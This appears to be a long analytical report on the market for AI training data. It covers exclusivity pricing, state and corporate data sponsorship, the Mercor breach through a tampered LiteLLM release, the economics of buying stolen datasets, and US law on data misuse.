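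A seller has to decide whether one customer will pay more for exclusivity than all the others would pay for ordinary licences. Suppose a vendor owns a set of office tasks that a leading developer and n of its rivals want, and that each would pay a fee F for an ordinary licence. While the leader is the only one with the tasks, it gains an extra G each month. The rivals need T months to match that gain with other data. Exclusivity is then worth G × T to the leader, on top of the ordinary fee, and the vendor gives up n × F by refusing the rivals. An exclusive sale can beat selling to everyone at once only if

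G × T > n × F

The figures in this table are invented, with an ordinary fee of $1.5 million.

| Situation | Monthly gain (G) | Months to match (T) | Value of exclusivity | Other buyers (n) | Fees lost | Better for the seller |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks that are easy to imitate | $1 million | 2 | $2 million | 5 | $7.5 million | Supply everyone |
| Harder tasks | $1 million | 6 | $6 million | 5 | $7.5 million | Supply everyone |
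| Harder tasks, fewer buyers | $1 million | 6 | $6 million | 3 | $4.5 million | Sell exclusively |
| Rare records | $1 million | 12 | $12 million | 5 | $7.5 million | Sell exclusively |

With five other buyers and a monthly gain of $1 million, exclusivity pays only if rivals need more than seven and a half months to match the data. That is a long time, given that open models have recently trailed the leaders by about four to ten months for all reasons combined. If Chinese developers are also willing to buy, and the vendor is willing to sell to them, the number of other buyers rises and an exclusive sale becomes harder to justify.

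A very large developer might gain much more from a short lead. If G were $5 million a month, exclusivity would pay for itself after a month and a half. The richest developers can therefore outbid everyone for a dataset they badly want. But their rivals may also offer more than the ordinary fee if they fear losing customers, which raises the price of exclusivity.

A seller can earn more by promising temporary exclusivity than by selling to everyone at once or to the leader alone. In the example of the harder tasks with five other buyers, selling to all six at once brings in $9 million, and selling only to the leader brings in at most $7.5 million. If the vendor instead gives the leader two months alone with the data, the leader pays up to $3.5 million, which is the ordinary fee plus two months' gain. If the five rivals will still pay $1.2 million each afterwards, they add $6 million, for a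 total of up to $9.5 million. This would explain the one- or two-month promises that AI Proem heard about in Beijing, which suit the vendor but give the leader only a short lead.

A company selling its own records also risks angering employees, breaking promises to customers or teaching a model to do the company's work. Each additional buyer is another place the files could leak from. An exclusive sale limits some of that damage, so a healthy company might prefer one even when several buyers would pay more in total. A bankrupt company has less to protect and needs money quickly. The Next Web notes that Meta tried to collect similar data from its current employees and paused the programme after they revolted.

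The largest obstacle to exclusivity is that rivals can buy from another seller. Suppose 20 companies have equally useful records, and the leader wants to keep all the records from its five rivals. At the invented fees above, it would have to compensate each company for $7.5 million in lost sales, or $150 million altogether, to protect an advantage worth $6 million. If it buys exclusivity from only one company, T is the time a rival needs to sign a contract with another company and train on its records.

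Google's exclusive use of Spirit's records has this weakness too, because other airlines also rearrange crews after storms and dispute suppliers' bills. Exclusivity lasts longer when a dataset, such as a tax authority's complete files, has no close substitute. Such data is seldom sold openly, so a developer usually needs a government or corporate partner to provide it.

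## What governments and corporate partners can supply

In *sponsorship*, a powerful backer supplies data to a project because it wants the project to succeed, whether or not the project could pay a market price. The backer may want new medicines, better weapons or a national AI industry. A tax authority, for example, doesn't auction its files, so if a developer gets them, it will probably be because a government wants that developer's project to work.

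A sponsor has a different reason from a vendor's for deciding how many developers to supply. It mainly wants somebody to produce the thing it needs. Suppose each developer that gets the data has an independent chance p of succeeding. With n developers, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If each developer independently has a 20% chance of success, supplying ten developers instead of one raises the chance that at least one succeeds from 20% to 89%. Supplying the other nine costs the sponsor little, because many developers can use the same data without depleting it. Sponsors therefore tend to share their data with several developers, unless it is so secret that every extra user is a danger, or developers refuse to invest without exclusive access.

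### American laboratories and the Genesis Mission

In November 2025 the White House announced the Genesis Mission, a Department of Energy programme that aims to use AI to double the productivity of American science within a decade (Zhang, 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*). The department's 17 national laboratories hold decades of measurements from accelerators, reactors and other machines that few others could afford to build. Myshatyn's slides from May, *Genesis Mission* (2026), present a plan to train the programme's models on these datasets. Grisham (2026), in *AI as a National Instrument for Science, Energy, and Security*, applies the argument for a lasting data lead to a country, calling the mission a national capability "that compounds scientific advantage over time".

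So far the mission has mainly delivered grants and infrastructure. Its first $320 million went largely to the national laboratories, according to Zhang's *Genesis Mission Starting to Take Shape* (2025). The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) reports a first-year total of 297 projects. GovCIO describes the launch of the American Science Cloud, which connects the laboratories' datasets, models and supercomputers, and Fermilab (2026) says its storage already serves that system. These grants and systems are useful, but they don't show that laboratory data has improved any model.

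Nvidia, AMD, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other companies have also contributed $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits (Wilkinson, 2026, *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits*). It is less clear what they get in return. President Trump's order creating the mission told the department to write rules on ownership, licensing and trade secrets for outside partners. The benefit to companies depends largely on whether those rules let them train their own commercial models on laboratory data. If a company's model can only consult the data inside a government system, as grounding data, the company gains a customer but no advantage over its competitors. Even with training rights, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would presumably get similar access, so none would gain an advantage over the others.

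Foreign governments may also get some access. In June 2026 the department and Japan agreed to a $1 billion partnership to share information, according to Axios' *Meet the official quietly leading Trump's science and tech push* (2026).

### China's 120,000 datasets

China's programme is broader. *How China Is Turning Data into Capital* (2026), a paper by the USCC, a commission that advises the US Congress, traces it to 2020, when officials declared data a factor of production, like land or labour. A framework for making money from data followed in 2022. The National Data Administration now encourages companies, hospitals and research institutes to build datasets for AI. It counted about 120,000 of them at the end of June 2026, totalling more than 1,565 petabytes, according to Xinhua's *China builds around 120,000 high-quality datasets* (2026).

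If that volume were all text, at about four bytes a token, it would be roughly 1,300 times Epoch AI's estimate of the world's usable public text. So most of it must be images, video and instrument readings, or repeated copies of the same material. The total grew by more than 60% in three months, which suggests that some of the growth came from officials registering existing collections.

A plan the agency issued in June shows more clearly what China lacks. The draft, the National Data Administration's *Implementation Plan* (2026), responds to a growing shortage of data, especially for robots and other systems that act in the physical world. People's Posts and Telecommunications News' *National Data Administration Launches Six Major Actions* (2026) lists labelling bottlenecks and poor quality among the problems the final plan tackles. Chinese developers have complained about the quality of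 the data they buy, so the government seems to have picked the right problems.

The government also intends to make its own data available for training AI models. The Jamestown Foundation describes a National Dataset Management Service Platform that would bring together data from different agencies. The data would be "physically distributed but logically centralized", which presumably means each agency keeps its files on its own machines while one system controls access. Officially approved exchanges would let the government audit who receives which data. The police and the social credit system would use the same datasets.

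A government that can instruct state-owned factories and hospitals to contribute data can avoid the refusals that American developers face. But officials who have to meet a target number of datasets can do so with bad ones. It is also unclear which developers have trained on the 120,000 datasets, or whether their models improved as a result.

### Ukraine's combat footage

Ukraine has gone furthest in putting state data to use. It has collected millions of hours of drone footage since Russia's invasion in 2022, according to The Decoder, and no company could commission anything like it. In January 2026 the government opened the Brave1 Dataroom, where developers train models on this kind of material. Its early collections consisted of ordinary and thermal images of aerial targets, and Ukrainian developers need security clearance to use it, according to Digital State UA. The Ministry of Defence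 of Ukraine's *Over 100 Ukrainian companies are already leveraging Brave1 Dataroom* names the American software company Palantir among its builders and emphasizes stopping Shahed attack drones.

In March, Ukraine offered its allies access to battlefield data, as Reuters reported in *Ukraine opens battlefield data access to allies' AI models* (2026). Developers send their training code to run on a secure platform, and they neither handle the footage nor can copy the data out, according to UNITED24 Media. A developer can therefore obtain a model that recognises a Shahed drone at night without obtaining the video used to train it.

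The terms suit Ukraine in other ways. Its defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, expects the arrangement to speed up the development of models that Ukraine can then use itself, according to a fuller text of the Reuters story on LexisNexis. He has also called the data one of Ukraine's "cards" in negotiations. A partner that trained once and left would soon have an outdated model, because both armies keep changing their equipment. CEPA, a think tank, says innovation cycles at the front last months or sometimes weeks. Euromaidan Press' *AI data for autonomous drone development* (2026) notes that Ukraine updates the datasets continuously. Partners therefore have a reason to stay on good terms with Ukraine, which can stop supplying them with data.

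The 100 companies are evidence that the data is being delivered and used. It is harder to tell how much foreign developers have trained there, or how many more drones the resulting models have helped shoot down.

### TuneLab: the model travels and the data stays

Companies can sponsor each other by trading data, or the benefit of it, for access to a model. The American drug company Eli Lilly launched such a scheme, TuneLab, in September 2025. Lilly had trained models on its laboratory results for hundreds of thousands of molecules, including data on their safety and on how the body absorbs and disposes of them. It estimates that the data cost more than $1 billion to produce, according to DCAT Value Chain Insights' *Lilly Launches AI Drug-Discovery Platform for Biotech Partners*. Few small companies could repeat the work, though the cost of an experiment is a poor guide to how much its results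 improve a model.

Selected biotechnology companies use the models free of charge. They pay by contributing training data, as Fierce Biotech's *Eli Lilly invites biotechs to use its new AI platform* explains, though neither they nor Lilly hand over any files. Buntz (2025), in *Lilly launches TuneLab, sharing AI drug-discovery models with biotechs*, describes the method, *federated learning*. Take a model that predicts how fast the liver breaks down a molecule:

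1. Lilly trains the model on its own experiments.
2. Each biotech receives a copy and runs it on its own computers.
3. The biotech trains its copy on its own laboratory results, which shifts the copy's weights slightly.
4. It sends back the shifts (the *update*) and keeps the molecules and results.
5. The platform, which a third party hosts, combines the updates and applies them to the shared model.
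6. The biotechs receive the improved model, and the cycle starts again.

In the usual version of federated learning, step 5 is a weighted average:

w_new = w_old + Σ (n_k / n) × Δ_k

Here w is one of the model's weights, Δ_k is how much company k shifted it, n_k is the number of examples company k trained on, and n is the total for all the companies. Suppose three biotechs have results for 200, 300 and 500 molecules, and their training shifts a weight by +0.10, −0.02 and +0.04. The shared weight then moves by 0.2 × 0.10 − 0.3 × 0.02 + 0.5 × 0.04, or 0.034. The platform does the same for every weight in the model.

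An attacker who sees a single company's update can still sometimes reconstruct training examples used to produce it, as researchers have shown since 2019. Combining the updates before anyone can read them reduces this risk. Adding random noise does too, but it makes the model less accurate. Averaging updates from three companies gives much less protection than averaging updates from fifty.

Pooling of this kind seems to work. In MELLODDY, a European project that ended in 2022, ten large drug companies trained models together without showing each other their molecules. All ten got better predictions. The gains were largest in safety and in how the body handles a drug, the areas TuneLab started with.

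Lilly gets to train on data it could hardly buy, because a small company's unreleased molecules are often its only valuable asset. Circle Pharma, one of the first partners, works on ring-shaped molecules that are probably rare in Lilly's own records. According to Drug Discovery News, Lilly makes no claim on its partners' intellectual property, but the catch is that its models may become the industry standard. Lilly also gives its partners much of the benefit of its data, however, and a biotech can join a second network because its results stay on its own computers. NVIDIA offers the underlying software, FLARE, to anyone. Lilly's lead over another large drug company therefore depends on signing up partners first and keeping them.

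### The Bodleian's old books

The University of Oxford and OpenAI announced a five-year partnership in March 2025. Oxford got research grants, ChatGPT accounts for 3,000 staff and help scanning books at its Bodleian Libraries, beginning with 3,500 dissertations from 1498 to 1884 (Bodleian Libraries, *Oxford and OpenAI launch collaboration to advance research and education*). In September 2026 the Guardian published internal documents showing that the scans had gone into OpenAI's training set. The original announcement hadn't explicitly mentioned this use (The News International, *Oxford gives OpenAI access to Bodleian Library for AI training*, 2026).

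Oxford denies hiding anything. It describes the material as modest in scale, out of copyright and not exclusive to OpenAI, and says the library will start publishing it online within months. Legal consent isn't an issue, because the authors are long dead and their copyright has expired. The complaint comes from staff, including members of the library's governance committee, who worried about its reputation. People also can't object to a use of the collections that nobody has told them about. The Bodleian's AI policy of 29 September (Bodleian Libraries, 2026) promises clear information about how the library allows others to use its collections. The policy followed a long consultation, so the timing may be a coincidence.

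OpenAI got very little text from the dissertations. The Bodleian Libraries' *Bodleian Digitisation Research project* reports about 125,000 images of them. At 500 tokens an image, that is some 60 million tokens, less than a thousandth of 1% of GPT-6 Astra's training text. The Bodleian has about 14 million printed items, which might hold more than a trillion tokens, but many are still in copyright, and other libraries have copies of many of the others.

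A library can also set stricter terms from the start. When OpenAI approached the Boston Public Library, the library insisted that anything it digitised would be available to everyone (Fortune, 2025). Sponsorship on those terms pays for new data and gives the sponsor at most a few months' head start. The British government is considering charging instead, under plans to license content from national institutions, as Milmo (2026) reported in *AI systems could use Met Office and National Archives data*.

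### Meta's stake in Scale AI

A developer can try to secure a supplier by buying part of it. When Meta took a 49% stake in Scale AI in June 2025, Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, left to run Meta's AI research but kept a seat on Scale's board. Google, Scale's largest customer, had planned to spend about $200 million with it that year. Within days of the deal, Google was reportedly preparing to leave and talking to Scale's competitors.

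Customers risked exposing their plans as well as losing their supply. A vendor can see from an order for training data where a developer's model is weak and what the developer plans to fix. Scale promised to keep this information confidential, but developers who bought from its rivals didn't have to rely on such a promise from a company that Meta half owned. OpenAI also ended its work with Scale, though it's less clear that the deal was the reason. OpenAI said it had been winding the work down for months beforehand because it needed more specialised data.

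The stake doesn't seem to have given Meta a data advantage either. By August, researchers in Meta's new laboratory reportedly preferred data from Surge AI and Mercor, although Meta denied that Scale's work was poor.

### Forcing Google to share

Courts can instead make a company share its data with competitors. In August 2024, US District Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in internet search. Part of the problem was the feedback loop that defenders of exclusive data describe, driven here by people's clicks instead of programmers' corrections. A small search engine never sees enough rare queries to catch up.

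*Search Remedies in Google Antitrust Case Can Work* (Sharma, 2026) summarises Mehta's remedy, which limits Google's contracts to be the default search engine and requires the company to share part of its search index and data about users' behaviour with "qualified competitors". The order runs for six years, according to PPC Land. Mehta excluded advertising data and narrowed the other datasets the government had requested. The outcome matters to AI developers because chatbots need to search the web. An OpenAI executive told the court that Google had turned down a request in 2024 for access to its search results.

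In Jones and Tonetti's terms, the order raises x̃, the share of another firm's data that a company may use, for several companies at once. How much that helps them is uncertain. Mehta's opinion describes a newer Google ranking model that outperforms earlier ones despite training on a hundredth as much data. If competitors can build similar models, they may need only a modest sample of Google's data, or Google's methods may prove to have been a larger part of its advantage than its data.

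The remedy has moved slowly. In *Why we're appealing the DOJ Search distribution case*, Google argues that sharing data would endanger people's privacy and discourage competitors from building their own products, and it asks for the sharing to be paused during the appeal. The government has also appealed, seeking to stop Google from sharing advertising revenue with Apple and others, as MediaPost reported in *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026). Both sides have asked for a hearing as soon as December 9, 2026, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*. They are still arguing in the lower court about what the order requires, and it isn't clear that any competitor has received data. Google is also fighting a European order to share search histories, as Schwartz (2026) reports in *Google Appeals European Commission's DMA Requirement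 To Share Search History Data*.

More than two years after the ruling, Google still has most of its advantage. A company with a new data lead could expect to keep it for years before a court made it share the data, which might be worth much less by then.

### Access that isn't for sale

Sponsors can supply data that isn't for sale, such as combat footage, government files and companies' undisclosed molecules. But the resulting advantage over outsiders is usually shared by a group, so it gives each member little edge over the others. More than a hundred companies use Ukraine's Dataroom, Lilly's models go to many biotechs, and the Genesis Mission gets help from competing developers.

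Outsiders may also find their own sponsor, since Russia has filmed the same war from the other side and Chinese hospitals treat many of the same diseases as American ones. The data sponsors provide is also mostly specialised. For example, thermal images of drones won't help a model with a company's accounting.

A sponsor would give a single developer a long lead by granting it exclusive access, for years, to training data useful for a large part of the economy. A government could do this with its tax and court records. None of the programmes above works that way, although a secret one might. Competing developers would fight such a deal if they heard of it, and the favoured developer would depend on ministers who might lose the next election. But while the deal lasted, rivals couldn't buy access to the data and might be tempted to steal it.

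## What a rival gains by stealing a dataset

In March 2026, thieves copied files from Mercor, which supplies expert data to OpenAI, Anthropic and other leading developers. Outsiders still don't know whether the files included expert tasks. If they did, anyone who bought the files could train on work that had cost Mercor and its customers a lot of money.

### The breach at Mercor

Mercor used LiteLLM, a free program that connects software to AI models from many companies. A hacking group called TeamPCP tampered with a separate security tool to get a LiteLLM developer's login details, according to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026). The group then published two versions of LiteLLM with hidden code that collected passwords and access keys from the computers it ran on. This is a *supply-chain attack*, in which the attacker reaches many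 companies at once through a product they all use.

The tampered versions of LiteLLM were online for only about 40 minutes, but TechInformed puts the software's downloads at nearly 95 million a month, or an average of roughly 88,000 every 40 minutes. Mercor said thousands of companies had been in the same position. The SANS Internet Storm Center (2026), which tracks such attacks, recorded Mercor as the first of TeamPCP's victims to come forward.

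Mercor's *Notice of Data Breach* (2026), a letter to its experts, confirms that an intruder had access to some of its systems from March 24 to 30 and downloaded data. On March 30 a second group, Lapsus$, claimed to have four terabytes of Mercor's files. In *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*, Nolan (2026) couldn't establish how Lapsus$ had got the files, but cited security researchers who thought Lapsus$ had begun working with TeamPCP.

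| | What Mercor confirms | What others claim |
|---|---|---|
| Total amount | No figure | About four terabytes |
| Mercor's software | Nothing specific | 939 gigabytes of source code |
| Experts' details | Sensitive information on a "very limited subset" of nearly five million experts | A 211-gigabyte user database and about three terabytes of interview videos and identity documents |
| Customers' information | A "very limited" impact | Datasets and details of secret AI projects |

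The middle column comes from the letter and from an update in which Mercor (2026) announced the end of its investigation. Most of the right-hand column comes from The Next Web, which drew on court filings and the hackers' own statements. The last entry comes from online reports that Nolan describes as unconfirmed. The claimed size of the theft also varies between reports. Smalley, in *Mercor confirms security incident tied to LiteLLM supply chain attack*, reports that Lapsus$ claimed only hundreds of gigabytes.

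Some of the claims are compatible with Mercor's account. According to one lawsuit, the breach exposed more than 40,000 people to identity theft. That is less than 1% of Mercor's experts, so Mercor could fairly call them a very limited subset.

The sizes in the right-hand column add up to about 4.15 terabytes, which is everything Lapsus$ claimed to have, and none of the items is a training dataset. This is some evidence that the thieves got little expert data, but it isn't conclusive, because expert tasks take up very little space. A billion tokens of text fit into about four gigabytes, and automatic graders are programs, so the tasks and graders could both be in the source code. The samples that Lapsus$ posted are also inconclusive. According to Nolan, they appeared to include office chats, internal tickets and two videos of contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems.

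Mercor says the impact on customers was small because many of them have the experts work on the customers' own platforms. If so, most of the custom data was never on the systems the intruder entered. This doesn't apply to the tasks that Mercor makes at its own expense and sells off the shelf, which it presumably stores itself.

Meta stopped its work with Mercor indefinitely while it investigated. OpenAI continued its projects but checked whether the thieves had taken any of its proprietary training data, according to TechRepublic's *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After LiteLLM-Linked Data Breach* (2026). The Next Web understood that Google was making its own assessment, and Anthropic declined to comment.

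Teiss reports in *AI recruitment startup Mercor says March data breach exposed client information* that Meta later said it had ended its relationship with Mercor after a security review. Yet Mercor said in its June update that "all frontier labs have increased their work with us". Both statements can be true only if Mercor doesn't count Meta as a frontier lab.

Contractors began suing on April 1, and HR Dive found at least four proposed class actions in one federal court that month. Most of the complaints concern personal data, but Wall Street Journal extracts published by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre describe other allegations, including that Mercor trained customers' models on material that other companies may own. Mercor disputes these claims as speculative. If the allegation about ownership is right, a buyer of the stolen files might get some material that a contractor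 had already taken from an employer.

It is unclear whether any developer has trained on the files, and one that had would have good reason to hide it. Kannegieter wrote soon after the breach that fast followers, especially in China, "will surely try" to get them, but did not name any that had succeeded. In its update, Mercor accused no developer of using the files. Its statement that there is no evidence of fraud covers only the experts' personal information.

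### The thief's arithmetic

Kannegieter reports that the thieves were allegedly asking $1 million for the files and would sell them to more than one buyer. By comparison, Mercor was paying its contractors over $1.5 million a day. Suppose the files contain all the work from d days, that this work cost c a day, and that a share u of it is usable. Buying the files at a price P is cheaper than paying experts to do the usable part again if

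u × c × d > P

If the files held 100 days of work, it would cost $150 million to replace, and the purchase would pay off if more than 1/150 of it, or about 0.7%, were usable. The 100 days are only an assumption, and the answer depends heavily on it:

| Days of work in the files | Cost to replace | Share that must be usable |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1.5 million | 67% |
| 10 | $15 million | 6.7% |
| 100 | $150 million | 0.67% |
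| 200 | $300 million | 0.33% |

Data Phoenix reported the $1.5 million figure when Mercor raised money in October 2025. By April 2026, TechRepublic was reporting more than $2 million, which lowers the share for 100 days to 0.5%.

If a task takes 13 hours of experts' time at $85 an hour, it costs about $1,100 to make, so a buyer needs about 900 good tasks to recover its $1 million. Applied Compute used about that many when it nearly doubled GLM-4.6's score on Mercor's test. Almost all of the files could therefore be useless to a developer, and the rest could still be enough for a noticeable improvement.

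However, the buyer doesn't know whether they contain any expert tasks. If it puts the chance at one in ten, the expected value falls by a factor of ten. For the purchase to be worthwhile, more than 6.7% of the 100 days' work would then have to be usable if there are expert tasks. The buyer can't inspect everything before paying, and a criminal gang won't guarantee what it sells.

The $1 million asking price is a reason to doubt that the files held $150 million worth of expert work, because sellers who believed they did would probably have asked for more. But the sellers had few possible customers and no easy way to prove what they had, and they could hope to sell the same files several times, so they might have set a low price anyway.

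More importantly, $150 million overstates what most rivals would save by stealing the data, because few would have commissioned all that work. A rival can often buy a similar set of expert data lawfully, at the resale prices of $1 million to $2 million that AI Proem heard about in Beijing. Compared with that, buying a stolen copy for $1 million saves perhaps a million dollars. Theft is much more attractive when nobody will sell, either because a customer owns the data outright or because the vendor refuses to deal with that developer.

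### What the arithmetic leaves out

Training on stolen tasks takes as much computing power as training on licensed ones, so the need for computing power doesn't make stealing tasks less attractive than licensing them. But it does limit who can benefit from theft. A small developer with 100,000 stolen tasks and few chips could use only a fraction of them in reinforcement learning.

The thief also has to work out how to use the data. The original developer will have decided how much of each kind of material to mix in, when to introduce it during training, and how strictly to grade the answers. Some tasks can't be run without the simulated software they were written for. Mercor's repairs to its own prompts and harness made a difference of about six points, which shows how much the setup can matter. If the stolen source code includes harnesses and graders, a rival might learn more from it than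 from the tasks.

Datasets also become less useful to a leading developer as its models improve. A follower's model is several months behind and may still fail tasks that the leader's model has mastered, so stolen tasks can be useful to the follower even when they are worthless to the leader.

The last omission is the risk of getting caught. In August 2026, Australian police working with the FBI arrested two men, aged 21 and 23, whom they accuse of belonging to TeamPCP. The charges against the younger man include dealing with the proceeds of crime, according to Help Net Security's *Two alleged TeamPCP hackers arrested over global supply chain attacks*. KrebsOnSecurity (2026) had learned his identity in June and had been talking to him since. If hackers are caught, a developer that bought data from them may be exposed too, because police may find its messages on their computers or the hackers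 may name it.

Two of these omissions are easy to add to the inequality. Let s be the share of the usable tasks that are still fresh enough to teach the model something, r the chance that somebody exposes the buyer, and L what exposure would cost it in fines, lost customers and retraining. The purchase now pays off if

u × s × c × d > P + r × L

Suppose half of the tasks are stale, the chance of exposure is 5%, and exposure would cost $500 million. With 100 days of work in the files, the right-hand side is $26 million and the left-hand side is u × $75 million, so about 35% of the work has to be usable. These inputs are invented, but they show that the risk of exposure can matter far more than the price. A large developer with American business customers could easily lose more than $500 million. A developer whose government wouldn't punish it, and whose customers wouldn't care, might lose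 almost nothing, in which case the files are still a bargain if they contain any expert work.

### What the victim loses

When a dataset is stolen, a victim can lose its exclusivity, the secrecy of its plans and its customers' trust. These losses can fall on different companies, and a victim can suffer one without the others.

A theft shortens the owner's lead only if the owner was keeping the data to itself. Suppose a set of tasks earns its owner an extra $1 million a month, and rivals would need six months to match it. If a rival gets a stolen copy after two months and trains on it for a month, the owner's lead ends three months early, which costs the owner $3 million. If the rival gets the copy after five months, the owner loses nothing, because rivals would have caught up by the time the training finished. Mercor's off-the-shelf tasks were never exclusive, so the main danger there is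 lost sales. Private test questions are an exception, because a leak would spoil them as a test.

A leak of training plans may do more damage than a leak of the data itself. The Next Web argues that the breach may have revealed how developers choose their data, instruct the people who label it, and train on it, and that these methods are harder for a competitor to reproduce than a dataset. If the stolen chats show, for example, that a developer has ordered thousands of tasks about disputed insurance claims, a competitor can hire its own insurance experts. It doesn't have to train on any stolen files, so nobody will find stolen material in its model.

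OpenAI suffered this kind of loss in early 2023. The New York Times reported in July 2024 that a hacker had got into the company's internal messaging system and copied details from a forum where employees discussed their latest technology. The hacker didn't reach the systems where OpenAI built and kept its models. OpenAI told its staff and board but not the public or the FBI, since the hacker had taken no customer information and appeared to be a private individual without links to a foreign government. OpenAI could choose whether to disclose the intrusion, whereas Lapsus$ announced the Mercor theft to make money from it. The public didn't hear about the OpenAI intrusion for more than a year, so there may well be others that remain undisclosed.

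A vendor can lose a large customer just because the customer's secrets might reach a competitor. Mercor lost some trust whether or not the thieves had anything useful. In April, neither Meta nor OpenAI could be sure what the intruder had copied, and Meta acted before finding out. Google had left Scale AI the year before because of who owned it, though nothing had been stolen.

A vendor also depends on the trust of its experts, who give it identity documents and recorded interviews. Mercor offered those affected by its breach two years of free credit monitoring. It says its network has since grown to more than five million people, so the breach doesn't seem to have deterred many.

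Mercor's customers would bear most of the first two losses, because they own the custom data and made the plans. Mercor bears the loss of trust and the lawsuits. If customers couldn't leave, a vendor would have too little reason to spend money protecting customers' secrets.

### Does theft discourage investment?

Kannegieter thinks thefts like this could reduce the supply of good data. If a company pays experts to build a dataset and competitors then get it for almost nothing, the competitors are *free riders*, who benefit without sharing the cost. A company that expects this may decide not to build the dataset.

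The logic is sound, but the size of the effect depends on how often thefts happen and how much harm they do. Suppose a dataset costs C to make and is worth V to its owner if nobody steals it. If the chance of theft is q, and a theft destroys a share h of the value, it is still worth making as long as

V × (1 − q × h) > C

Suppose a dataset costs $10 million to build and is worth $15 million. A 10% chance of a theft that destroys half the value reduces its expected value to $14.25 million, so the company would still build it. The company would give up only if the probability of theft, multiplied by the share of value destroyed, exceeded a third. This would happen if, for example, theft were more likely than not and destroyed two-thirds of the value. But if the dataset were worth only $10.4 million, the original 10% risk would be enough to make it a bad investment. Occasional theft therefore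 stops projects that were barely worth doing, while most others still go ahead.

Mercor's business has kept growing since the theft. Kannegieter cites a report that its annualised revenue had recently reached $1 billion at the time. By June it was above $2 billion, according to SiliconANGLE's *Mercor raises $750M at $20B valuation to take AI agent evaluation* (2026). In November, Foody (2026) announced in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* that investors including Nvidia and Salesforce had put in $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion, twice that of October 2025. Mercor plans to spend part of the money on more environments where AI agents can practise office work, which is the kind of investment that free riding should discourage.

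These figures look better than they are. Dina (2026), in *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune*, points out that the revenue is gross, so it presumably includes what Mercor pays its experts. Some of the $750 million went to employees selling their shares, and Mercor hasn't said how much. Mercor is only one company, and it might have grown faster without the breach.

Still, the growth is good evidence against a strong version of Kannegieter's argument, in which one serious theft frightens buyers and investors away from expert data. They knew about the theft and spent more. The growth is much weaker evidence about free riding itself, because it isn't clear that anyone benefited from the data without paying for it. A real test would be whether an owner paid for another similar dataset after a rival had trained on the stolen one, matched the owner's model, and taken its customers.

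Buyers may also have reacted in ways that Mercor's revenue doesn't show. A developer worried about theft can keep ordering the same amount of data but insist that experts work on its own platform, or it can bring the work in-house. Meta may have moved its spending to another vendor. In each case, total investment in data stays about the same, but one supplier loses.

Jai Das, whose firm Sapphire Ventures took part in the November round, told SiliconANGLE that Mercor had built "something hard to replicate" over several years of working with the leading developers. He has an interest in saying so, but his point may explain why investors weren't more worried. Stealing Mercor's data doesn't give a rival its ability to find a thousand tax lawyers next month and get usable tasks from them. If expert tasks lose their value within months, a vendor's income depends on the tasks it will sell next year,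 which a thief can't take yet.

The free-riding argument is stronger for data that is expensive to produce and stays useful for a long time, such as the laboratory results behind Eli Lilly's TuneLab. A molecule's toxicity doesn't change, so a thief could still train on those results in ten years, and Lilly would have no newer version to put it back ahead. If drug companies expected such thefts, they might well run fewer experiments to produce training data. But most of the experiments that produce this data are also meant to find drugs that the company can patent.

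Repeated thefts could also change the calculation for vendors like Mercor by raising q. LiteLLM (2026) acknowledges that attackers published another tampered version through its own release system on October 21, despite the precautions it took after March. Mercor announced its new funding less than three weeks later. The investors had probably agreed the terms before October 21, so the funding is weak evidence of how they would react to a second breach at Mercor.

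### Theft by governments

A government's hackers could quietly pass a stolen dataset to a favoured developer, which would pay nothing and run little risk of prosecution at home. Unlike Lapsus$, they wouldn't advertise the files or post samples, and they wouldn't need to sell anything. Kannegieter, speculating as an outsider, suggests that more sophisticated hackers than Lapsus$ may also have been after Mercor's data.

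American officials have linked state theft of data to AI for years, mostly by warning about what a government could do with it. In February 2020, the Justice Department charged four members of the Chinese military with breaking into the credit agency Equifax in 2017 and taking the personal details of about 145 million Americans. The attorney general, William Barr, said that such thefts could feed China's development of AI tools. The charges didn't allege that anyone had trained a model on the stolen data. Names, birth dates and credit histories would be more useful for choosing people to recruit as spies than for teaching a model to do office work.

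The 2026 report on Chinese developers by the NSA, the FBI and CISA does allege use in training, but it concerns distillation rather than datasets that hackers copied from a company's computers. Neither case is an example of a stolen dataset improving a model.

Officials could have evidence that a foreign developer trained on a stolen dataset but be unwilling to publish it. Publishing it might require an intelligence agency to reveal that it had a source inside the company or access to its computers, and the agency would probably then lose that source or access.

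## Where the law draws the line, and whether misuse can be proved and undone

A company that thinks a rival has trained on its data can sue, and sometimes prosecutors can bring charges. In the United States, four kinds of law are most likely to help. Computer-crime law protects the machine that holds the data, trade-secret law protects the data's secrecy, copyright protects its wording and other expression, and contract law enforces promises about its use. A rival can break one of these laws without breaking the others.

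### Four tests

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act forbids people to enter a computer without permission, or to open parts of it that are closed to them. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court overturned the conviction of a Georgia police sergeant who had taken money to look up a number plate in a police database. He had not violated the Act because his login was valid, even though he was supposed to use it only for police work. Under that ruling, whoever broke into Mercor's systems committed a computer crime, but an employee who sells files from a folder he is allowed to open probably does not commit one, though he may still be guilty of stealing trade secrets. Britain's Computer Misuse Act is stricter, and courts there have convicted police officers for looking up records without a work reason.

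The Defend Trade Secrets Act covers information that is valuable because competitors don't have it, provided its owner has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. The owner must also show *improper means*, such as theft, bribery or a breach of a duty of confidence. A company that uses a secret taken by someone else is liable if it had reason to know the secret was taken improperly. Working the secret out independently is lawful, and so is taking apart a product to see how it works. In *Motorola v. Hytera*, engineers who left Motorola for Hytera, a Chinese maker of two-way radios, took thousands of technical documents with them. A Chicago jury awarded Motorola about $765 million in 2020. The trial judge reduced the sum, and an appeals court upheld most of the result in 2024.

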